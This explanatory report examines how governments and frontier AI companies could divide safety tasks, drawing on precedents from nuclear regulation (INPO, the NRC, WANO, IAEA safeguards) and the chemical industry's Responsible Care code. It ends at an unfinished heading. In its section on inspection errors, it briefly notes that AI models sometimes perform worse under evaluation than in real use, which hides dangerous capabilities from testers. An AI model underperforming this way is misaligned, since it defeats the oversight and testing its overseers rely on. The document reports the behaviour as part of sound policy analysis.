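# How governments and AI companies can coordinate on frontier AI risk: models and precedents

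## What governments and AI companies each control

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of private companies build these models, and governments worry about frontier risk, the severe harm a model could cause through misuse, accident or loss of human control. The United Kingdom wants an international agreement to limit that risk, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to use the country's presidency of the G20 group of large economies to broker one, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). But the UK has little authority over these companies. Companies based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, and *Guardrails for growth* (House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) places those companies outside UK jurisdiction. *International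 AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of the proportions: just under 65% of the "notable" models that appeared in 2024 came from the United States and about 24% from China.

### What each side holds

AI companies hold the models and most of the information about them. They know what data went into training, what safety problems came up during training and how a model scored on internal tests. Bengio and colleagues point out that much of this stays private. The companies also employ many of the people who can interpret the results, and they are usually the first to know when something has gone wrong. Economists call this an information asymmetry, meaning that one party knows things the other needs and cannot easily find out.

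Access to a model removes only part of an AI company's advantage over outsiders. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) identifies seven sources of asymmetry between the two, including logs of how people use a system after its release and the infrastructure needed to analyse it. An evaluator who has the model but not the logs can test it and still know little about how it behaves in actual use. Universities and ministries cannot easily build their own copy either, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

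Outsiders know least about the models that a company uses only in-house, which may be more capable than anything it sells. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem in which a regulator needs facts such as the amount of computing power used in training to establish its authority over a system, but cannot compel the company to disclose those facts until it has established that authority. Laws in California and New York partly address this problem by requiring large developers to submit confidential quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, although the companies write these summaries themselves.

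Governments can make safeguards compulsory by law, penalize violations, and negotiate treaties with one another. They can also block trade. The US government bars Chinese firms from buying the most advanced chips, and it briefly used export controls to block foreign access to technology from Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. The UK government has no comparable power over Anthropic.

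States also have classified information about the people who might misuse a model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests models and has no regulatory powers. According to its *Our Research Agenda*, it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the defence laboratory and the wider national security community to identify which attacks AI could make possible. A company can measure how well its model finds flaws in software, but an intelligence agency is more likely to know whether a hostile group is looking for that kind of help, and against which targets.

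### Five ways to divide the work

Possible arrangements range from self-governance, in which companies set, check and enforce their own rules, to state oversight, in which a public authority sets or approves the rules and can compel companies to follow them.

Governments have the smallest role where a company relies on its own policy. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic decides which capabilities call for stronger protection, publishes reports on the risks of its models and arranges for outsiders to review them. It can also change the policy, which it completely rewrote in February 2026 and revised four more times by July.

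An industry body adds pressure from competitors. Its members agree on a common standard and inspect one another's sites, as nuclear power station operators do. The body can embarrass or expel a member that does not meet the standard, with or without the backing of a state regulator.

Companies can also make voluntary commitments to a government. These are public, but no law obliges the companies to keep them. One example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though the signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The accord is weaker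 than a legal backstop, a state power held in reserve that takes effect if voluntary arrangements fail. A backstop has to exist before the failure, because major legislation typically takes years and a company can give little weight to a penalty that parliament has yet to draft. Private bodies sometimes draft the commitments instead of governments. According to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit, drafted the ten Dumfries House Principles, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others had signed by December 2026.

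Under co-regulation, the law sets the duty, and industry or private auditors help write the rules or check compliance. California requires large developers to have a framework for managing catastrophic risk but lets them write it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to satisfy both the California act and the European Union's code of practice. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) proposes a more ambitious design, in which private regulators compete for the companies' business under conditions that governments set.

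Under licensing, the state does most of the work. A developer needs its approval before going ahead, and state inspectors examine the evidence. *Certified Safe* (2024) outlines a licensing scheme for frontier AI that would cover only the largest firms' largest projects. Because an expensive approval process is hardest on newcomers, the paper suggests subsidising them, perhaps from applicants' fees.

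Governments have recently favored lighter regulation. In September 2026, representatives of all G20 members endorsed the Carolina Principles, a non-binding American text which says that countries should avoid creating new AI regulators, Business Standard reported.

### The six tasks

These five labels are coarse. A country may have strict rules but no inspectors, or excellent inspectors who cannot impose penalties. It is more useful to ask who performs each of six tasks in any arrangement. The right-hand column of the table groups by task the ten gaps that the Commons committee found in the UK's framework for AI safety.

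| Task | What someone has to be able to do | Gaps in the UK's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits | Decide which risks are unacceptable and which safeguards a model needs | No definitions of acceptable harm; too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse |
| Getting access | Examine a model, its test results and the relevant records | No statutory power to obtain access to models |
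| Checking claims | Find out whether a company's statements about safety are true | No independent verification; no required evidence of safety before release |
| Reporting incidents | Tell an outside body when something goes wrong | No mandatory reporting; too little protection for whistleblowers |
| Stopping dangerous activity | Halt training, internal use or release | No power to restrict or halt deployment; too few controls on training and internal use |
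| Penalising breaches | Make a breach cost the company something | Inadequate liability and redress |

Two of these tasks have stricter forms. Pre-deployment access lets an outside body test a model before its release, while the company can still change it or hold it back. Independent verification is a check by someone the company does not control, so an auditor the company can dismiss over an unwelcome finding may not count as independent.

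AISI already does some of the testing, with the companies' consent. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that such cooperation does not guarantee pre-release access or disclosure of incidents. It also does not guarantee action when the company and the public body disagree about whether a model is safe.

### Why a company may drop a safeguard it would rather keep

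Suppose two companies each plan three months of safety testing before a release. Neither falls behind if both test, but if only one does, its rival reaches customers first. Bengio and colleagues describe this pressure and add that a company saves money by skipping a safeguard, while much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on third parties.

Anthropic's own policy shows this pressure. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, recounts that early versions committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place. The February 2026 rewrite made delays depend on competitors' positions. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a comparably powerful model, it will delay development until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant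 lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with comparably powerful models have contained the risk, it will match or exceed their protections. In other cases, it makes no firm promise to wait but says it would strongly consider it.

OpenAI made a similar reservation in April 2025. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall danger. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met those conditions.

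Companies need information about their rivals to carry out conditional promises like these, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack enough to know which scenario applies. Information asymmetry therefore exists among companies as well as between companies and governments. Credible inspection of every company might be enough to reassure a firm that would willingly keep the safeguard if its rivals did, but a firm that would cheat even while its rivals complied would also need to face a penalty.

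*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) gives some support to the idea that binding rules can help the companies they bind. It models a developer of a general-purpose model and a specialist company that adapts it. Weak rules for the specialist alone could make the final product less safe, because the developer could spend less on safety and leave the specialist to make up the difference. Suitable minimum standards for both companies worked as a commitment device and could leave both better off. The paper models a supplier and its customer, whereas frontier AI companies are direct rivals, so the result applies to them only by analogy.

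### When keeping the safeguard pays

For the firm that needs a penalty, a simple condition describes the choice. It keeps a safeguard when

p × F ≥ g

where g is the gain from dropping the safeguard, p the chance of being found out and F the resulting loss. The idea goes back to Jeremy Bentham in 1789 and to an influential article by the economist Gary Becker in 1968, as Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, recount.

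A hypothetical company would gain £50m by skipping a round of testing and lose £200m if discovered. It keeps the testing only if p, the chance of discovery, is at least 25%, because a quarter of £200m is £50m. At a 10% chance, the expected loss is £20m, so the company skips the test. Without better detection, the loss would have to rise to £500m for the company to keep the testing.

Becker's reasoning suggests that raising the penalty is the cheaper remedy, since fines cost the state little and inspectors cost a lot. It works less well for catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it owns and a disaster might do far more damage than that. Polinsky and Shavell also distinguish between punishing a dangerous act and punishing the harm that follows. If skipping the test causes an accident one time in twenty, and investigators trace half of all accidents to their source, then punishing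 the invented company only after an accident makes p 2.5%, and F has to be £2bn. A penalty for skipping the test can be much smaller, provided that someone can check whether the company ran it.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar calculation for data protection in India, also with illustrative figures. Compliance costs 10 crore rupees a year (a crore is ten million), and a fine plus lost reputation costs 350 crore, so compliance is worthwhile once the joint chance of breach and detection reaches about 3%. The paper concludes that the regulator's capacity to detect breaches matters more than the size of the fine. That holds when compliance costs far less than the penalty. But a few months' lead in frontier AI may be worth far more to a company than the cost of protecting personal data, and in that case both p and F matter.

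Inspectors also make mistakes. Polinsky and Shavell note that failing to punish the guilty and punishing the innocent both weaken deterrence, because each error narrows the difference in expected punishment between breaking a rule and keeping it. If inspectors in the invented case reach the wrong verdict 10% of the time in each direction, the required p rises from 25% to about 31%. Tests of AI models are prone to such errors. According to Bengio and colleagues, models sometimes perform worse under evaluation than elsewhere, so a test can miss a dangerous capability.

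Where access is voluntary, the firm partly controls p, the chance that inspectors find a missing safeguard. It can offer a finished model and withhold the logs, or allow a week for tests that need a month. If full access would make p 40% and the company's terms halve that to 20%, the firm no longer gains by installing the safeguard. In 2024, Computer Weekly reported that British MPs were concerned that AISI could not get unreleased models that companies had agreed to share.

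F is lower in a country that does not enforce the rules, and companies can move their activity there. If fines make up £120m of the £200m loss and lost customers the other £80m, then in a country that levies no fines, F is £80m and p has to reach 62.5%. OpenAI has warned that even modest rules could push AI development towards places with little oversight. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the claim that competitors abroad are unregulated. China has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023, and Baidu's chatbot waited roughly six months for its security assessment. This is good evidence that a major rival accepts delay for the sake of control, but it doesn't show how many companies would relocate to a country with no rules at all. Moving laboratories and data centres also costs money.

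The condition omits several factors. It treats g as fixed, but a company that mainly fears falling behind gains much less from dropping a safeguard that its rivals keep. If g drops to £10m, a 5% chance of discovery is enough. Some safeguards also pay for themselves. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models business customers who bear safety-related costs and will therefore pay more for a safer model, though they have less reason to pay to protect strangers. Lawsuits add to F, but courts have trouble tracing harm to a particular design choice. The people who run these companies may also sincerely fear what they are building, and if so, they will keep some safeguards at a loss. It is hard to measure from outside how far that concern survives competition.

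### When the regulator serves the industry

Stronger state powers are not enough on their own, because a regulator can come to serve the industry it oversees, a problem known as regulatory capture. Capture can involve bribery, but *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stresses that it need not be corrupt. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* lists subtler routes: lobbying, shared professional circles, and reliance on information that only the industry can supply. A captured regulator looks less closely for violations, which lowers p, and imposes lighter penalties, which lowers F, even though the statute stays the same.

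*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) considers AI especially exposed to capture, because the technology changes fast, companies know more than officials and a few firms hold most of the resources. This exposure is hard to avoid. AISI, for example, needs companies' cooperation to see their models, and it has hired experts from leading AI companies because they understand the technology. These conditions make capture possible but are not evidence that it has happened. The House of Lords' *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) urged stronger governance and transparency measures for the institute and its parent department. Licensing carries a related danger, because large developers can lobby for safety requirements that smaller competitors cannot afford, which would protect the established firms.

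Some writers conclude that private bodies should regulate AI, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues for this over a central state regulator. But private inspectors paid by the companies they inspect have a reason to be lenient. Competition between inspectors is supposed to prevent this, with governments withdrawing approval from lax inspectors. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* acknowledges that such competition may fail where only two or three companies develop a given type of AI.

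## Nuclear power: operators inspecting one another under a state regulator, 1979 to 2011

In March 1979, mechanical failures and operators' mistakes partly melted a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. It was the worst accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power, although its health effects were very minor according to *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* (Nilsen, 2026). Less than six months later, the electricity companies that ran the country's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), also inspected the plants and could close them.

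### Why the utilities let their peers in

The presidential commission on the accident concluded that meeting the regulator's requirements was not enough, and recommended that the industry set and police its own standards. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, describes INPO as supplementing the NRC, not replacing it.

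The utilities also had a financial stake in one another's conduct, because an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. Ellis (2015), in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, counts 237 plants ordered between 1965 and 1978 and 97 cancelled, although rising costs and slower growth in electricity demand explain some of the cancellations. Liability law added to this shared stake by requiring every reactor operator to contribute to compensation after a very costly accident. The blogger Devanney, in *why is inpo far more effective than*, writes that the plants were "the effective insurers of each other". Joseph Rees's 1994 history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, takes its title from the same idea.

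Frontier AI companies share some of this exposure, since a disaster caused by one company's model could bring restrictions on all of them. But most American utilities in 1979 were local monopolies, so they could teach a neighbouring company to run its reactor better without losing customers to it. Companies selling rival AI models could lose customers by helping each other in this way.

### From the visit to the insurance premium

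INPO sets performance objectives that go beyond legal requirements and leaves each utility to decide how to meet them. GAO notes that INPO has no legal authority over its members and relies on pressure from their peers.

A team then visits the plant, and in 1991 each plant could expect a visit about every 17 months. Austin (1988), an executive at the utility Philadelphia Electric, sent the NRC papers that include field notes from a 1985 visit to the company's Peach Bottom plant. INPO's own evaluators worked there with two "peer evaluators". For each subject, they recorded the objective, what they had seen and what should change. On one sheet, they wrote that managers were too little involved in supervising daily work and recommended that managers watch operations and maintenance more often.

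The team presents its findings to the utility's chief executive at an exit meeting. INPO also gives the plant a confidential overall rating, which in the 1980s had 5 as its lowest category. Plants with poor ratings could expect a "progress check" and an early return of the full team. According to Reliabilityweb's *learning from the transformation of commercial nuclear power*, the chief executives meet once a year in a closed session, where they see the plants ranked from best to worst. An executive with a failing plant therefore has to face other executives whose business it endangers.

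Insurance gives operators a financial reason to satisfy INPO. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which the utilities sponsor, covers damage to plants and the cost of buying replacement electricity. As a condition of insurance, NEIL asked Philadelphia Electric to have INPO send NEIL every evaluation of the company's reactors. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that INPO's practices also help insurers decide whether to cover a reactor and at what premium. Devanney goes further, saying that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance. The link was narrower in 1991, when the plants' liability insurers did not receive INPO's reports.

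The NRC keeps some distance from INPO's evaluations. Under rules it adopted in 1990, its inspectors stationed at a plant must read INPO's evaluation and make sure that the utility has reported any serious safety problem it describes. They may not take a copy away or use the evaluation as grounds for enforcement. GAO found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections, although the NRC had reduced one type of special inspection in 1982 because INPO was doing similar work.

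### Peach Bottom

INPO recognized the problems at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant with two working reactors, more than two years before the NRC shut it down. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described this history in a confidential January 1988 letter to a Philadelphia Electric board member.

INPO's evaluators reported declining performance at the plant in December 1984. A year later they put it in category 5, the lowest, and Pate told the chief executive that its standards were unacceptably low. Managers reacted so defensively at the exit meeting that INPO sent a special letter about it. In April 1986 Pate went to Philadelphia to speak privately with the chief executive and the chief operating officer. The NRC fined the company $200,000 in June 1986 for a series of operator errors, and in November its chairman met the chief executive privately. INPO found some improvement in its evaluation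 that autumn and moved the plant up to category 4.

Yet it took outsiders in the control room to expose the worst problems. In late 1986 the company had hired six engineers from General Electric to help make the operators more professional. The engineers found operators asleep or inattentive on duty, complained to managers without success and then went to the NRC. The agency received information about the sleeping on 24 March 1987, according to NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). A week later it gave the company 36 hours to shut down the one reactor still running. The legal ground was that the agency no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would run the plant safely, as restated in NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988).

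INPO then pressed the company harder. At the company's request, it assembled five people from the industry to advise on the recovery, but managers gave them a milder account of events than the company's own investigation supported. When INPO asked to see the investigation material in December 1987, the company refused. Pate telephoned the chief operating officer and insisted that a safety organisation had an inherent right to the facts. Three days later, an INPO manager was reading about seven inches of interview papers. In them, at least one witness described an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep, and there were accounts of video games and rubber-band fights.

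Philadelphia Electric treated this as misconduct by operators, while INPO blamed head office. In August 1987, Pate warned a committee of the company's board that the recovery plan might well persuade the NRC to allow a restart, but that the company was unlikely to change how it managed its reactors. The NRC did not accept the company's explanation either. In September its chairman, Lando Zech, rebuked the executives and told them the plant would not reopen soon (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1987). INPO put the plant back in its lowest category the same month.

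In his letter of January 1988, Pate recommended bringing in enough outside talent and holding senior managers to account. He also asked the chief executive to pass the letter to NEIL, the plant's other owners and the heads of the NRC. When Austin forwarded it on 29 January, he told the NRC that senior management accepted full responsibility and that the company was looking outside for someone to lead its nuclear business.

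The NRC later proposed a fine of $1.25m, the largest in its history, and fines of $500 to $1,000 for each of 33 present and former operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*. In 1989 it let the plant restart. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reports that the agency's staff believed the company's changes had addressed the root causes.

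### Did INPO need the regulator?

In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees calls INPO's approach communitarian regulation, meaning that members of an industry hold one another to shared standards. Rees argues that the NRC was essential to its success, because a utility that ignored its peers still had a regulator to fear.

The Peach Bottom case supports him, because INPO had the right diagnosis from 1984 but could not get the company to act on it. In terms of the compliance condition, INPO's visits made detection likely, but detection had few consequences for the company until the NRC shut down the reactors. INPO also helped by keeping attention on head office when the company wanted to discipline operators and move on. The NRC might have focused on head office without INPO, however, since it had criticised the company's management in 1986 and rejected the company's explanation in September 1987,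 well before Pate wrote his letter.

Devanney gives the credit to shared liability and insurance and has little regard for the NRC. Peach Bottom does not fit that account well. Philadelphia Electric told INPO in November 1984 to send its evaluations to NEIL, so the insurer should have known about the lowest rating more than a year before the shutdown. If NEIL raised the premium or threatened to withdraw cover, that was not enough to fix the plant's problems.

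Peach Bottom alone cannot settle the question. It is well documented because things went badly there, and a utility that quietly did what INPO asked would have left far fewer records. Rees's well over a hundred interviews help with that problem, but people from the industry had reasons to speak well of an institution they had built.

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a presidential commission considered a body like INPO for offshore drilling. The commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said that any such body would supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

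### Fewer unplanned shutdowns, and who should get the credit

American reactors now shut down unexpectedly much less often than they did when INPO began. Camacho cites 1998 modelling research from MIT that linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

The trend alone doesn't show that INPO caused the improvement. The NRC was changing over the same years. It created a separate enforcement office after Three Mile Island, and it raised the number of plants that received a special inspection of their management from three in fiscal year 1979 to ten in 1981. Owners also had a financial reason to avoid shutdowns. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs about $10m. Staff were gaining experience too. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, so there are no American non-members to compare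 them with. Fewer shutdowns also don't necessarily mean more safety, because shutting a reactor down is sometimes the safe thing to do.

The uncertainty matters in 2026 because the NRC wants to inspect less. Nilsen saw an internal proposal to cut annual inspection hours by 40%, and by 56% for emergency preparedness. An NRC official defended it by saying that these inspections find few problems at plants whose owners have good practices. The agency's chair, Ho Nieh, has likewise pointed to the industry's strong safety culture. But if the prospect of an NRC inspection helps keep standards high, inspections that work would also find few problems. An NRC staff member told Nilsen that inspectors had found significant problems that the plants had missed, though the staff member did not expect the cuts to lead to another major accident.

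INPO's membership is also less secure than it was. Camacho counted nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors, only one of which had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Another hoped to join within the year, and an adviser to a third said it was too early to commit until the NRC had decided how to oversee very small reactors. Many of these companies are years from producing electricity, so they may yet join. For now they have no plant for INPO to inspect and little experience of depending on other companies' reputations.

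### Secret ratings

INPO has always kept its evaluations from the public. It told GAO that people at the plants would speak less openly if outsiders could read the results, and that a utility facing public criticism would become defensive and focus on meeting the legal minimum. Publishing them would also make INPO look like a second regulator.

In 1984 a campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, asked the NRC for the reports in which INPO warns its members about incidents at other plants, and the dispute went to court. Experienced NRC and INPO staff testified that confidentiality was essential to candour, according to D.D.C.'s *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1990), the ruling of the federal trial court in Washington. INPO said it would stop handing over the reports voluntarily if they became public. In 1991 a panel of appeal judges wanted better evidence and asked for testimony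 from working-level employees about their willingness to talk. The full appeal court set the panel's decision aside in D.C. Circuit's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), ruling by seven votes to four that information given to the government voluntarily is confidential if the provider would not normally publish it. This rule made the employees' testimony unnecessary.

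GAO found that INPO's secrecy kept some safety information from the public. The NRC was publishing about 90 safety notices a year, but it had dropped about 12 over two years because INPO had already warned the plants privately. In one case, NRC staff were drafting a notice about wrongly set pressure-relief valves, a fault that could disable a safety system, when INPO's warning came out. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices even when INPO had already issued a warning. Some information still reached the public, because utilities had to report the underlying events to the NRC and those reports were public.

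According to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*, Public Citizen, the campaign group behind the Critical Mass project, compared 56 INPO documents with the NRC's assessments of the same plants. It concluded that the NRC had failed to address problems INPO raised in all eight areas the group examined. Some differences are expected, because INPO holds plants to a higher standard than the law does. But outsiders who aren't allowed to read the documents can't tell whether a difference is harmless or a neglected danger.

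Peach Bottom weakens the case for complete secrecy. The managers held back the worst facts from INPO despite confidentiality, and people living near the plant could not look up its rating while the company was ignoring it. The case for keeping individual workers' statements secret is stronger than the case for keeping the overall rating secret, and the regulator should be able to see both.

### The model abroad

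The explosion at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in 1986 persuaded operators elsewhere that they too could be harmed by an accident at another operator's plant. In 1989 they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which sends teams of peers to plants around the world and keeps its findings confidential, much as INPO does. No worldwide regulator backs WANO, and its members answer to national authorities that vary in strength.

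In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and cut off the power that cooled its reactors, and three cores melted. WANO's reviews had concentrated on how people operated a plant and largely took its design as given, including its protection against the sea. American inspectors had encountered a smaller version of this problem in the 1980s. The NRC examined the management of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1984, and a series of equipment failures and operator errors later disabled the system that supplied water to the plant's steam generators. The agency then switched to inspections that covered hardware as well as management.

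Japan's regulator did not make up for what peer review missed. According to Nilsen's account of an interview with Allison Macfarlane, a former chair of the NRC, the regulator in effect let the operator of Fukushima police itself, including through self-inspections that overlooked safety problems. Macfarlane blames years of collusion between the government and the company. On Rees's argument, we would expect trouble where peer review is backed by a weak regulator, as it was in Japan.

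WANO's members agreed in October 2011 to extend the reviews to emergency preparedness, severe accidents, the storage of used fuel and some aspects of design. They also agreed to review each plant every four years instead of every six, but WANO still could not order operators to make changes such as building a higher sea wall.

### Counting plutonium, and what AI has instead

Safeguards inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna, are meant to detect whether a country is diverting nuclear material to weapons. They do not test whether a reactor is safe to operate.

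Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state without nuclear weapons promises not to acquire them and signs a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The companies or agencies that run its nuclear sites keep accounts of the uranium and plutonium they hold. A national authority collects the accounts and reports them to the IAEA, whose inspectors check them by counting items, weighing containers and taking samples. Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. The state is responsible for keeping its promise, even when companies keep the accounts. States are also responsible for what their companies do under the chemical weapons inspection system.

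This works because the material is physical and hard to make. The IAEA treats about 8kg of plutonium as the amount at which it can no longer rule out that a country has made a bomb. If a site's records show 8kg more than inspectors can find, someone has to explain the difference. But the accounts cover only what a state declares. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside its inspected sites until inspectors uncovered it after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access in the states that accept it.

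In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's leaders suggested that the most powerful AI projects would eventually need something like an IAEA, with authority to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. They proposed tracking computing power and energy use, which is sensible because counting the models themselves would work poorly. A trained model is a computer file, so someone could copy it and an inspector would still find the original in place.

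The chips are a better candidate because they are physical objects, few companies can make the most advanced ones, and training a leading model takes thousands of them. But counting chips does not reveal what they are computing. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips save occasional snapshots of a model during training, which inspectors could later use to check the developer's account of the training run. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) concludes that verifying AI agreements could become about as manageable as nuclear verification has been, provided governments prepare. They would need secure ways to inspect chips without exposing company secrets, and an early inspection system that they could quickly expand.

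That condition is demanding, and two difficulties would remain even if governments met it. First, any limit based on computing power would need regular revision, because better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less of it, whereas the amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics and changes little. Second, such a limit would not cover how carefully a company tests its model or protects it from theft. INPO and WANO are closer precedents for those questions than the IAEA, but their teams have to judge people's conduct, which is harder than measuring a quantity of material.

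### Who did the six tasks

| Task | American nuclear plants | IAEA safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits | The NRC set the legal minimum; INPO set higher standards | States, by treaty |
| Getting access | The NRC by law; INPO through membership | IAEA inspectors, under an agreement with the state |
| Checking claims | NRC inspectors and INPO's visiting teams, separately | IAEA inspectors, who compare operators' accounts with the material |
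| Reporting incidents | Utilities, to the NRC by law; INPO spread the lessons among its members | The state, which must report losses of material |
| Stopping dangerous activity | The utility itself, or the NRC by order | The state; the IAEA cannot close a site |
| Penalising breaches | The NRC through fines; INPO through peer pressure and its reports to NEIL | The IAEA's board can refer a state to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions |

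## Ozone, chemical weapons and biological weapons: treaties negotiated with industry, 1985 to 2001

American chemical companies shared a reputation, much as the nuclear utilities did. In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's standing. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's main trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), introduced Responsible Care, a voluntary code on safety and pollution. Two treaties also put binding limits on chemical companies: the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which governments finished negotiating in 1992. An attempt to add inspections to the ban on biological weapons failed in 2001.

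### Responsible Care: a code without inspectors

All of the CMA's roughly 180 member companies had to adopt the code. It contained more than 100 management practices but no limits on pollution, and each company set its own targets. King and Lenox write in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet the instruction to keep reducing waste by using less office paper or by redesigning its production process. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the form. Unlike INPO, the CMA sent no inspection teams. It could expel a company that persistently ignored the code but had never done so, and a member of its board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The CMA was lenient partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another for breaking a joint agreement.

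In a study published in 2000, King and Lenox used the pollution reports that American factories have had to send to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) since 1987. This let them track both members and non-members of Responsible Care. Their sample covered 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Of these companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl (rubbing) alcohol. They then estimated how much a factory would normally emit each year, given its size and branch of the industry. Each factory's score was the difference between its actual emissions and that estimate. A company's score was the average of its factories' scores, with larger factories counting more.

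Members began dirtier than comparable non-members, and their scores then improved more slowly. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. But after the code began, non-members improved faster than before, while members kept improving at about their old pace.

A stricter test, which compared each company with itself over time, found no significant difference, but few companies joined or left the programme in those years, so the test could not show much. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that membership had not helped than that it had done harm. They also acknowledged that members might have reported their pollution more fully than other companies, which would have made members look worse at the start.

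King and Lenox attribute this to free-riding. Companies with poor records had the most to gain from the code's reputation, and after joining they could do little and still look like the other members. In terms of the compliance condition, p was low because nobody checked, and F was low because nobody expected expulsion. King and Lenox add that members were protecting their reputation, not the air or water. Fishermen who overfish soon have fewer fish to catch, but a trade association can sometimes repair a reputation by changing public opinion of the industry. They suggest that a code like this needs "informed outsiders" who can examine individual companies and impose penalties.

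### Auditors who certified procedures

The association later introduced outside verification. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it said that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme would have third-party verification. From 2005, every member had to hire an accredited auditing firm to visit its headquarters and factories. The first round of audits was due by the end of 2007, and members needed a new certificate every three years.

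*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found that certification had no significant effect on how often accidents happened or how severe they were.

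The scope of the audits probably explains much of this. According to an early draft of the emissions study (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado 2013), auditors confirmed that a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals. They did not hold it to any level of emissions. The share of the code's original activities covered by statutes and regulations also rose from 13% in 1988 to 75% in 2002, so certified companies were partly proving that they did what non-members had to do anyway.

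Andrew King became more favourable. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he credits the industry with responding constructively and cites research in which members were more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. But that research came out in 2005, the year certification started, so it is weak evidence about the auditors, and the later studies are better. An auditor of an AI company could likewise confirm that it has a committee and a testing procedure without finding out whether its model is safe.

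### Why DuPont changed sides

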